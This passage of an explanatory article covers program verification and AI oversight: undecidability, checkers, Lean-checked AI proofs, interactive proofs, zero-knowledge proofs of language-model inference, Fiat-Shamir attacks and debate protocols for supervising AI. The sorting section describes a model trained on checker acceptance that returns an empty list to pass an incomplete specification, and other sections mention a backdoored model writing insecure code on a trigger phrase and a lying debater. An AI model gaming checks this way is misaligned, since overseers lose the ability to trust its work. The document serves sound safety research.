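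Other machines encode hard problems in mathematics. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops if the odd numbers in this sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers behave like coin flips, the probability that this ever happens is about 10 to the power of −224 million. This is strong evidence that Antihydra never stops, but it isn't a proof. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to prove for decades without success.

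With enough states, such proofs become impossible for some machines. A 25-state machine stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem this can't be proved from them. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that no one would ever prove the value of S(5). Blanchard and colleagues now make the same prediction about S(6), partly as a joke.

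### Which programs does a checker have to accept?

The Busy Beaver Challenge had to settle every machine, including the 13 that needed their own proofs. A checker that decides which programs may run has an easier task, because it doesn't have to accept every safe program. Suppose a company requires its checker to accept all payroll scripts that follow a certain template and never to accept an unsafe program. The checker may then either accept or reject any other safe program.

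Pérez-Acle calls a set of programs a *separator* if it includes every program the checker must accept and no program it must refuse. His theorem states that a checker that always answers can meet both demands exactly when some separator is decidable. If the checker may never answer for some programs, a confirmable separator is enough. In his example, the checker must accept all programs that load a number and return it. These programs have only two instructions, so the checker can recognize them from their text.

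The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't help if the checker must accept every safe program. No procedure can decide in general which programs are safe. The theorem is useful in practice because it replaces that question with one a company may well be able to answer, namely which programs it needs.

A list that is easy to check can leave out many safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on every machine of a simple finite kind with three, four or five states, including more than five million with five states. One list accepted a machine only if the forbidden action appeared nowhere in it. The share of safe machines on that list fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the number of states grew. For secrecy, a list accepted only machines that never publish anything, and the share of compliant machines on it fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

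These numbers measure how crude the lists are rather than the effect of undecidability, since a checker could classify these finite machines exactly. Larger machines have more room for a forbidden action that they contain but never reach. People who write programs for a checker with this rule can leave the unused action out, so a list may reject a much smaller share of safe programs in practice than it does in a count of all possible machines.

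### When an AI writes the proof

In proof-carrying code, a language model can write the program, the invariants and the proof. The checker rejects a wrong proof no matter who wrote it, so a model that fails nine times out of ten wastes computing time but doesn't make the checker unsound. AI systems have had some success with proofs about programs. In 2025, Blanchard and colleagues reported that AI systems had proved 58% of the first 100 lemmas in the Coq proof for four-state machines.

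The largest public test of this division of labor so far comes from mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems. According to Quartz (2026), all ten came with Lean proofs that never use "sorry", which marks an unproved step. On October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which came from about 4,000 problems according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

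About 42% of the main results have a machine-checked proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others depend on human readers, who soon found mistakes. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

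A Lean proof doesn't always cover the main result of the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, the Xena Project, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. According to the blog, OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. Still, a reader who assumes that "the proof is checked in Lean" refers to the main theorem would be wrong about roughly one in eight of these papers.

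The code can also prove the right theorem in a different way from the paper. This seems to have happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks that the code does reflect a solution. If he's right, the theorem is proved, but the check doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

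Even a correct proof of a clearly stated theorem may not establish what people wanted to know. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the related prize problem explicitly excludes this form unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. If the objection is right, the prize problem is still open even if Lean accepts the whole proof.

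A checked proof also doesn't certify the model that wrote it. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which number in the thousands according to the company. That list would only let people estimate how reliable the model is. Similarly, if a checker has certified a thousand programs written by a model, the next one still needs its own proof, and the model's advice to its users comes without a proof.

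With software, someone also has to write down what the program should do, and can easily leave something out. Suppose a sorting program is only required to output a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a checker will correctly certify it. The requirement should also state that the output contains the same items as the input. A person writing a sorting program is unlikely to exploit the omission. But if developers train a model by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts its program, returning an empty list earns the same reward as sorting and is much easier to prove correct.

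## Can a powerful prover convince a weak checker about a long computation?

Suppose a company pays a data center to run a program for a month, and the data center returns a single number. The company can't repeat the run, and there may be no invariant that explains why the number is right. A record of every step would be a certificate, but reading it would take about as long as the run. In the 1980s cryptographers found that a checker can take much less time if it asks the prover questions the prover can't predict and accepts a tiny chance of error.

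Such an exchange is an *interactive proof*. As Thaler (2023) defines it in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, the checker and the prover both know a function f and an input x. The prover claims that f(x) = y, the two exchange messages, and the checker accepts or rejects. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the checker accepts with probability at least 2/3.
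- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the checker accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

These probabilities come from the checker's own coin flips, so they hold for every claim, regardless of which claims provers tend to make. The thresholds are arbitrary. If true claims always pass, a checker that repeats the protocol 40 times and rejects after any failure accepts a false claim with probability below 10⁻¹⁹.

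Interactive proofs need both coin flips and conversation. Without coin flips, the prover could predict every question and write down the whole conversation in advance as an ordinary certificate, so the checker could confirm only answers to problems in NP. Coin flips without a conversation probably don't take the checker beyond NP either, but they can save time. For example, to check a claimed product C of two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices A and B, the checker can pick a random list x of 10,000 numbers and compare C·x with A·(B·x). This takes 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion to multiply the matrices the usual way, and even one wrong entry in C almost always makes the two results differ.

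### Checking a sum with a few questions

Most practical interactive proofs rely on the *sum-check protocol* of Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial over all ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. Thaler's example is

g(x, y, z) = 2x³ + xz + yz

The eight values of g add up to 12. All calculations are modulo a large prime p, so only the remainder after division by p counts, but the numbers here are too small for this to matter.

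The prover first leaves x open and adds up g over the four combinations of y and z, which gives 8x³ + 2x + 1. It sends this polynomial to the checker, which tests whether the values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 11, add up to the claimed 12. To check that the prover sent the right polynomial, the checker then picks a random number for x, say 2. The polynomial equals 69 there, so the prover now has to show that g(2, y, z), summed over y and z, is 69. This is the original task with one variable fewer. After three rounds no variables are left, and the checker computes a single value of g itself.

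The table compares an honest prover with one that claims the sum is 13.

| | Honest prover, claims 12 | Cheating prover, claims 13 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Value at the random x = 2 | 69 | 71 |
| Second message | 34 + Y | 34 + 3Y |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 34 + 35 = 69 | 34 + 37 = 71 |
| Value at the random y = 3 | 37 | 43 |
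| Third message | 16 + 5Z | 16 + 11Z |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 16 + 21 = 37 | 16 + 27 = 43 |
| Value at the random z = 6 | 46 | 82 |
| The checker computes g(2, 3, 6) = 46 | Accepts | Rejects |

The cheating prover passes every test until the last one. It can't send the true first polynomial, because its values add up to 12, not 13. If it sends a false polynomial, it escapes only if the checker happens to pick a number at which the false and true polynomials agree. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three numbers, so the chance of this is at most 3/p. Otherwise, the prover has to defend another false sum in the next round. The variables y and z have degree 1, so each of the other rounds adds at most 1/p, and the prover's total chance of escaping is at most 5/p. For p = 2⁶¹ − 1, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

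With eight terms, the protocol takes longer than adding them up. But each additional variable doubles the number of terms and adds only one round. A sum over 40 variables has about a trillion terms, but the checker needs only 40 short rounds and one evaluation of g. The prover does only a constant factor more work than computing the sum.

### From one sum to a whole computation

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how to apply sum-check to general computations. Their *GKR protocol* treats a computation as a layered circuit in which each gate adds or multiplies two numbers from the layer below. In one of Thaler's examples, the inputs are 3, 2, 3 and 1. Four gates compute 3 × 3 = 9, 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 1 = 1. Two more gates multiply these results in pairs to give the outputs, 9 × 4 = 36 and 6 × 1 = 6.

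The checker could test a few randomly chosen gates, but a single wrong gate among a billion can falsify the output, and the checker would almost certainly miss it. The protocol therefore encodes each layer as a polynomial. If the four middle gates have the numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11, their polynomial is

W(x, y) = 9(1 − x)(1 − y) + 4(1 − x)y + 6x(1 − y) + xy

At (0, 1), W equals 4, the value of gate 01, and it gives the other three gate values in the same way. If a prover changes the 4 to a 5, W changes by (1 − x)y, which is zero only if x = 1 or y = 0. The error therefore shows up at almost every point beyond the four gates, so one random point is almost always enough to find it.

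The checker doesn't know W, because that would require computing the gates. But it can use sum-check to reduce a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer below. If W₀ encodes a layer and W₁ the one below it, then W₀(r) is the sum, over all pairs of gates b and c in the lower layer, of

add(r, b, c) · (W₁(b) + W₁(c)) + mult(r, b, c) · W₁(b) · W₁(c)

For a gate a, add(a, b, c) is 1 if a adds the values of b and c, and 0 otherwise. The function mult does the same for multiplication, and both extend to other points as polynomials. At the end of the sum-check, the checker needs the values of W₁ at two random points. The prover supplies both values, a short exchange combines them into a claim about one point, and the procedure repeats one layer down. The bottom layer consists of the inputs, which the checker knows, so it can test the last claim itself.

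For a circuit with n inputs, d layers and S gates, the checker's time is proportional to n + d · log S, as long as the wiring is regular enough for the checker to evaluate add and mult quickly. With 100 layers of eight million gates each, the prover sends about 16,000 numbers. In the original protocol, the prover's time was polynomial in S, but later versions reduced it to a constant multiple of S.

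The checker's time still grows with the number of layers. This growth is manageable for computations that run well in parallel, like a neural network's forward pass, which has few layers and many gates in each. But if each step of a program depends on the one before, the obvious circuit has about as many layers as the program has steps, and the checker saves no time.

For a program with s bits of memory, the checker can avoid this problem by treating the run as a path through the program's 2ˢ possible states and asking whether one state leads to another. Squaring the matrix of single-step transitions about s times in a row answers this question, and the checker can test each squaring with sum-check. The checker's running time is then polynomial in s and the input length. However, the prover has to work with all 2ˢ states, even if the program visits only a few. Thaler describes a 2016 protocol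 by Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum that avoids this extra work and needs only a constant number of rounds.

### What the checker has to assume about the prover

The method with the 2ˢ states also proves the theorem IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time checker can confirm every yes answer through an interactive proof. One prover can therefore convince such a checker of any correct answer that a procedure can find with a polynomial amount of memory. The checker assumes nothing about the prover. The question of whether a program with m bits of memory ever does the forbidden thing X is in PSPACE, so a prover could demonstrate whichever answer is correct. A prover could also demonstrate that a neural network has no counterexample among its inputs, if that is true. Every safe network therefore has an interactive proof, although some probably have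 no short certificate.

As Thaler notes, no real-world prover can solve large problems such as counting the solutions of a formula in the worst case. For a formula of length S with N yes-or-no variables, the honest prover in the standard protocol takes time proportional to S² · 2ᴺ. With 100 variables, 2ᴺ is about 10³⁰.

Other results let the checker confirm more, or do less work, in return for an assumption about the prover.

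| Result | What a polynomial-time checker can confirm | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE | Answers that take polynomial memory to find | None |
| MIP = NEXP | Yes answers with certificates of up to exponential length | Two provers can't communicate during questioning |
| Probabilistically checkable proofs | Yes answers to NP problems, by reading a few symbols | The prover can't change the proof after the checker chooses where to look |
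| Succinct arguments | Yes answers to NP problems, from a very short proof | The prover can't break the cryptography |

A checker with two provers can question them separately, as a detective questions two suspects in separate rooms. Neither prover knows what the other was asked, so a false story is hard to keep consistent. The theorem MIP = NEXP shows that this works for every problem in EXP, including whether a program does X within 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Again, the provers would first have to compute the answer.

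A *probabilistically checkable proof* is a written proof in a redundant format that spreads any error over much of the text. The checker reads a few random symbols and almost certainly rejects a false claim. Because the proof is already written, the symbol it reads at one position can't depend on which positions it read earlier.

In practice, the prover holds the text and could change it after seeing the checker's questions. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how cryptography can prevent this. Before any questions, the prover sends a *hash* of the text, a short fingerprint that anyone can calculate. Any symbols it reveals later have to match the fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to produce two texts with the same fingerprint. The result is called an *argument* rather than a proof, because convincing arguments for false claims exist, but finding one takes an infeasible amount of computation.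 *Succinct* arguments are much shorter than the computation, and the checker's time grows roughly with the number of digits in the computation's step count.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result that an always-correct checker working alone needs about as long as the program runs. The prover still has to run the program, so an argument that it didn't do X in a month-long run normally becomes available only after a month of computing, even though the argument is quick to check. These results all concern computations written out in full. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over to computations that consult an oracle, such as human judgment.

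### Two entangled provers and the halting problem

The two provers can also share *entanglement*, a quantum connection that coordinates their answers without letting them send messages, while the checker remains an ordinary computer. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved in *MIP∗=RE* that such provers can convince a polynomial-time checker of every yes answer to a confirmable problem (RE is the class of confirmable problems, and the asterisk stands for entanglement).

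The proof translates any program M into a game. The checker sends each prover a question, the provers answer without communicating, and a fixed rule determines whether they win. If M halts, the provers can win with probability 1, or as close to 1 as they like. If M never halts, no strategy wins with probability above 1/2, so the chance of winning 20 games in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty straight wins are therefore strong evidence that M halts. The checker's time depends on the length of M and not on how long M runs. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025), a thesis, describes this as an experiment of limited duration that could certify that a machine halts, with no limit on how long the machine takes to do so.

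The checker's time is limited, but no computable function of M's length bounds the entanglement the provers need. If one did, a computer could search all strategies up to that bound and find out whether any given M halts, which is impossible. The theorem is therefore about what a checker could confirm in principle, since nobody could build the provers for every program.

The theorem also lets provers convince the checker only that M halts, not that it runs forever. If M never halts, the provers lose at least half of their games on average, but they might also lose because they played badly, so losing doesn't show that M runs forever. A different game wouldn't help. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021), a guide to the related mathematics, explains that a computer can list strategies that come arbitrarily close to every one with a finite amount of entanglement and calculate how often each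 wins. If some game let provers demonstrate that M never halts, the computer would eventually find a winning strategy and so confirm that M runs forever, which no algorithm can do for every machine that never halts. The guide's remark that two entangled provers can convince a checker "whether or not" a machine halts is therefore too strong.

The provers can show the checker that a program does something harmful, even if the harm comes after more steps than anyone could run. For safety, it is more important to confirm that a program never does the harmful thing, but this remains impossible to do for every safe program, even with the provers' help.

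*MIPco=coRE* (2025) proves that under a broader mathematical model of entanglement, the commuting-operator model, provers can convince the checker that a program never halts but not, in general, that it halts. But the search argument still applies to every strategy with a finite amount of entanglement, so for some programs the provers would need strategies that no finite quantum system can approximate, and nobody knows how to build such provers.

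### What it costs to prove a language model's answer

Succinct arguments work in practice, and since about 2024 researchers have used them on language models. A customer who sends a prompt to a company normally can't tell which model produced the reply. If the company attaches a succinct argument to the reply, the customer can check that the reply came from the promised model without having the weights.

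The prover first turns the model into a computation on whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences between machines. It then uses sum-check to prove that the matrix multiplications are correct. For functions such as the exponential, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a precomputed table. The company publishes a fingerprint of the weights in advance, which prevents it from switching models.

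Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, attribute this partly to the arithmetic, since AI chips excel at imprecise calculations with small numbers and proofs need exact ones modulo a prime. The prover also has to process every intermediate value of the computation, not just the weights. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that a model with 32 billion parameters produces about 600 billion such values for a text of 16,384 tokens.

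The table shows how costs have changed. The systems differ in hardware and security, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

| System | Model | Text per proof | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 32 tokens | 21.8 s | Not stated | Not stated |
| ZKTorch | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1 token | 2,646 s | Not stated | Not stated |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | Not stated | 388 s | 2.4 s | 183 kB |
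| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Not stated | Under 200 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, in batches of 24 | Not stated | 18.8 MB |

*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reports a proving time of under 25 seconds for GPT-2, and Xia and colleagues give the exact figure. *ZKTorch* (2025) presents a general tool that handles 61 types of network layer, and *DiFR* (2025) gives the tool's time per token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) provides the measurements for zkLLM on the smaller Llama model. Solberg built Sable and also describes FlashProve, a competing system from Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so it takes much less computation to prove than its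 size suggests.

Older judgments about feasibility are out of date. In 2025 *DiFR* called these proofs impractical, citing an estimate that a 2,000-token reply from the 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days to prove. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. Newer systems prove the whole reply at once, which works because a single pass over the finished text shows what the model would have chosen at every position. In February 2026 *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still put proving at thousands of times slower than ordinary use. Solberg reports a slowdown of 41 to 50 times and a cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. He measured the slowdown against his own software for running the whole-number model, and he has published the code.

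Based on these numbers, checking the proof also seems slower than rerunning the model on the prover's hardware. If proving takes 92.5 seconds and is 41 to 50 times slower than running the model, running it takes about two seconds on the graphics processor. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor, but the checker doesn't need the weights or the graphics processor.

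Sable's proofs can also reveal the weights. They aren't *zero-knowledge*, meaning they disclose more than whether the claim is true, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model. He therefore recommends Sable only for models with public weights. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights.

Some systems reduce the work by proving only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly selected parts of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Sampling protects less well against a prover that changes only one part. If a model has 80 layers and the checker examines eight at random, it misses a single altered layer nine times out of ten. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the prover reveal the values along a path of neurons through the network, which takes 12 milliseconds to check.

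### The right model, not the right answer

According to Solberg, a Sable proof establishes that a model with particular weights, given a particular prompt and random seed, produced a particular reply. Each proof covers only one prompt. The company can produce a valid proof even when the reply is dangerous medical advice, or insecure code that someone trained the model to write whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase.

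The narrow claim concerns the whole-number version of the model, so a company that wants to prove its replies has to serve that version to customers. For Qwen2.5, it chooses the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. According to Solberg, a Sable proof covers the random choice of words and the point at which the reply stops. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as valid.

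These proofs are more useful for safety when combined with other evidence. Suppose an auditor has tested a model and published the fingerprint of its weights. A proof can then show that a reply came from the audited model, not a cheaper or altered one. Companies can also prove test results without revealing their weights. Xia and colleagues describe a system in which a developer proves how well a model scores on inputs an auditor chose. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations on a 512-token input took 131 seconds, and checking took less than half a second. The proof makes the score trustworthy, but the score covers only the chosen inputs.

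### When the prover can predict the questions

An interactive proof convinces only the checker who asked the questions. Anyone else who reads the transcript has to trust that the questions were random and that the prover didn't know them in advance. To make a proof that anyone can check, developers use the *Fiat-Shamir transformation*. The prover calculates a hash of all its messages so far and uses the result as the checker's next question. A good hash function's output looks random and changes completely with any change to the input, so the prover can't easily choose messages that produce a convenient question.

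Security proofs for this method usually treat the hash function as truly random, which no real hash function is. *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, warns that such idealizations can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. Solberg's figure of about 10⁻³¹ for the chance of error in Sable relies on the same idealization.

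Researchers had long known that the transformation fails for some protocols, but those protocols were designed to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a standard argument based on the GKR protocol, which is also used in practice. For every choice of hash function, they constructed a circuit and a convincing proof of a false statement about the circuit's output. The attack resembles the program that contains its own checker and does the opposite of the verdict. A circuit can compute the hash function too, so its designer can build it to exploit the question that the hash function will produce.

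They also showed that for any circuit and any desired output, there is another circuit that computes the same function but lets a prover "prove" that output, whether or not it is true. Testing a circuit on many inputs therefore doesn't show whether it is safe to use with this argument, because security depends on how the circuit is written and not only on what it computes.

The attack matters most when the prover can choose the circuit, for example on a service that accepts strangers' programs along with proofs of what those programs output. In a proof about a language model, the circuit usually follows from a published architecture, so an attacker would first have to get a specially prepared version accepted. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, calls the result exciting in theory but says it applies in highly contrived situations and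 is unlikely to break real systems. A checker can avoid this attack by sending its own random questions, but it then has to interact with the prover during the proof.

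## What if the computation being checked depends on human judgement?

Suppose a language model drafts a contract of 1,024 passages, and a company wants to know how many put it at risk. A program could count the risky passages, but only a lawyer can judge which ones are risky. For the program, the lawyer is an *oracle*, a source of answers that it can query but not inspect. A search engine or a sensor can also be an oracle. If an AI model outputs a count of 37, the company would like to check it without asking the lawyer about every passage.

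### Why the algebra stops working

Interactive proofs about ordinary computations rely on polynomials. At the end of the sum-check protocol, the checker evaluates a polynomial at a random point, which it can do because it has a formula for every step of the computation. Nobody has a formula for the lawyer's judgements. The checker could in principle build a polynomial from her answers, but its value at a random point depends on her answers to all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit questions. The checker can't ask her about the random point either, because that point generally doesn't correspond to a question she could read.

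A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when the program, the prover and the checker can all query the same oracle, whichever oracle it is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that neither IP = PSPACE nor the theorem about probabilistically checkable proofs relativizes. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This is right for any requirement that only people can judge, but it seems too strong in general, because a proof that a reply came from an audited model is useful and involves no oracle.

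In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no efficient interactive proof with a single prover works for every computation with an oracle. Chen and colleagues explain the intuition. Suppose a program makes a million yes-or-no queries to an oracle whose answers are random, and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is even. A prover who changes one answer changes the output. If the checker repeats 1,000 of the queries, it has a 0.1% chance of including the one whose answer was changed. Interacting with the prover doesn't help, because the other answers contain no information about that one.

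### Two provers who disagree

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who is right. In the mathematical version, the judge is a polynomial-time checker that can query an oracle.

Suppose the contract has 38 risky passages, but Alice claims it has 37 because she left out passage 701. In each round, Alice states the count at the middle of the disputed stretch, and Bob picks the half he considers wrong.

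| Round | After passage | Alice's count | True count | Bob disputes passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 20 | 20 | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | 29 | 30 | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | 25 | 25 | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | 27 | 28 | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | 26 | 26 | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | 26 | 26 | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | 26 | 26 | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | 27 | 27 | 701–704 |
| 9 | 702 | 27 | 28 | 701–702 |
| 10 | 701 | 27 | 28 | 701 |

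Alice must now claim that passage 701 leaves the count at 27, and the checker asks the lawyer about that passage alone. Alice would have lost even if she had told different lies along the way. If her claims about both halves of a stretch were true, her claim about the whole stretch would be true too, so when that claim is false, Bob can always pick a false half. If Alice is honest, both halves are right and Bob loses whichever he picks. The debate takes 40 rounds for a computation of a trillion steps.

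Debates of this kind can settle every problem in PSPACE. For a program with m bits of memory, only the first 2ᵐ steps matter, so m rounds of halving are enough, and Alice only has to state m bits in each. Debates with a polynomial number of short statements can't settle more than PSPACE, because a program can work out who wins under perfect play by going through all possible debates one after another, which takes a very long time but little memory. This result relativizes, because the checker does no algebra and only looks at one step.

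### Provers with limited computing power

Bob picked the right halves because he knew the true counts. Irving, Christiano and Amodei assumed provers with unlimited computing power. Such provers could also follow a program for 2³⁰⁰ steps, which AI models can't do.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore ask for *doubly-efficient* debate, in which the honest prover needs little more work than the computation itself and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The halving protocol achieves this. For a computation with T steps and S bits of memory, the honest prover's time is proportional to T · log T and the checker's to S · log T, and the checker asks the oracle at most one question. In another of their protocols, Alice writes down every step and Bob points to one he considers wrong. The checker reads only that step and the entries it depends on, so its time no longer depends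 on S.

People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem for oracles with random answers. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes a study for a flaw in its method. She has to state what share of people would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. She and Bob then draw a random number together to get a yes with that probability or otherwise a no, and the review continues from that answer. If Bob objects to her estimate, the checker asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

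For this to work, small errors in the estimates must not add up to a large one. The theorem assumes a number K such that, if no probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K · δ. Suppose a contract passes only if a reviewer approves each of 1,000 passages. If the chance of approval for each passage falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that the contract passes falls to 37%, so K is over 600. The protocol reduces the number of questions only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

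The number of questions people must answer is proportional to K² and doesn't grow with the length of the computation. With the constants in the published protocol, people would have to answer the disputed question about 20 million times for K = 1 and about two billion times for K = 10. Even then, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice only a 60% chance of winning, so the checker has to repeat the debate. A more careful proof could probably reduce these numbers.

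Developers would mainly use such debates to train models. The provers predict what people would say, so only the checker's questions take up people's time. After training, nobody judges the debates. Users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so Bob's ability to find mistakes limits how reliable the answer is.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to have a complete argument that people could check step by step. For a large piece of software, she would have to document why every line works. She would have less work if she could split a claim into parts and expand only the part that Bob disputes. But this allows *obfuscated arguments*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after they came up in experiments.

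*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, because a quick test shows that x isn't prime. He would have to factor x to find out which one, and widely used encryption relies on nobody being able to do this. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right, and then Alice divides that range again. His chance of guessing right every time until a single number is left is about 10⁻³⁰⁰.

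Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. She can lie without knowing which of her claims is false, while Bob has to find the false one. Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute, which isn't true in this case.

### Asking for probabilities instead of mistakes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing Bob's task. In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob assigns a probability to each combination of true and false parts. Alice must then choose a part and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns points in proportion to his error. The debate continues with that part, and people judge the final part.

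In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. He is then certain that x isn't prime, even though he considers each of Alice's ten claims 90% likely to be true. Alice can't take advantage of this because she doesn't know where the factor is, so Bob's estimate is right on average whichever range she picks.

The main theorem states that against any Alice, some Bob can do this with limited extra computation. The proof constructs this Bob with a procedure that nobody could carry out, because it needs the correct answers. It therefore doesn't show that training will find such a Bob. The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of parts. This is about a billion for ten parts, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

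An honest Alice can also lose if her argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Suppose each part is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is *ρ-stable* if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ · ε. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this is stable with ρ = 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A proof with 100 steps that fails if any step is wrong has ρ = 100.

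Bob can beat Alice's false claims on average even if her arguments are unstable. But her true claims lose if she has no stable argument for them, as with many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having Lean check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. It assumes that Bob adapts to Alice's strategy, so developers would have to update Bob several times for every update to Alice. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. The corrected version appeared in July 2026.

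### Letting Bob choose at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the correction, presents a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice again splits her claim into parts, but now she also states which parts are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these statements. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, and the debate continues with it.

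Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical method. If most of the 99 don't, then at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support the method, a single false claim could change the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. He would object that the argument is too sensitive. For other ways of combining the individual claims, Bob can use a linear program to calculate the best probabilities for choosing which claim to check.

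After d rounds, Bob has caught a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With five rounds and ρ = 4, this is 1 in 1,024, so 5,000 debates expose a false claim with more than 99% probability. Each debate ends with one question to a person, for a total of 5,000 questions. Following every part through all five rounds would take 99⁵ questions, or about 9.5 billion.

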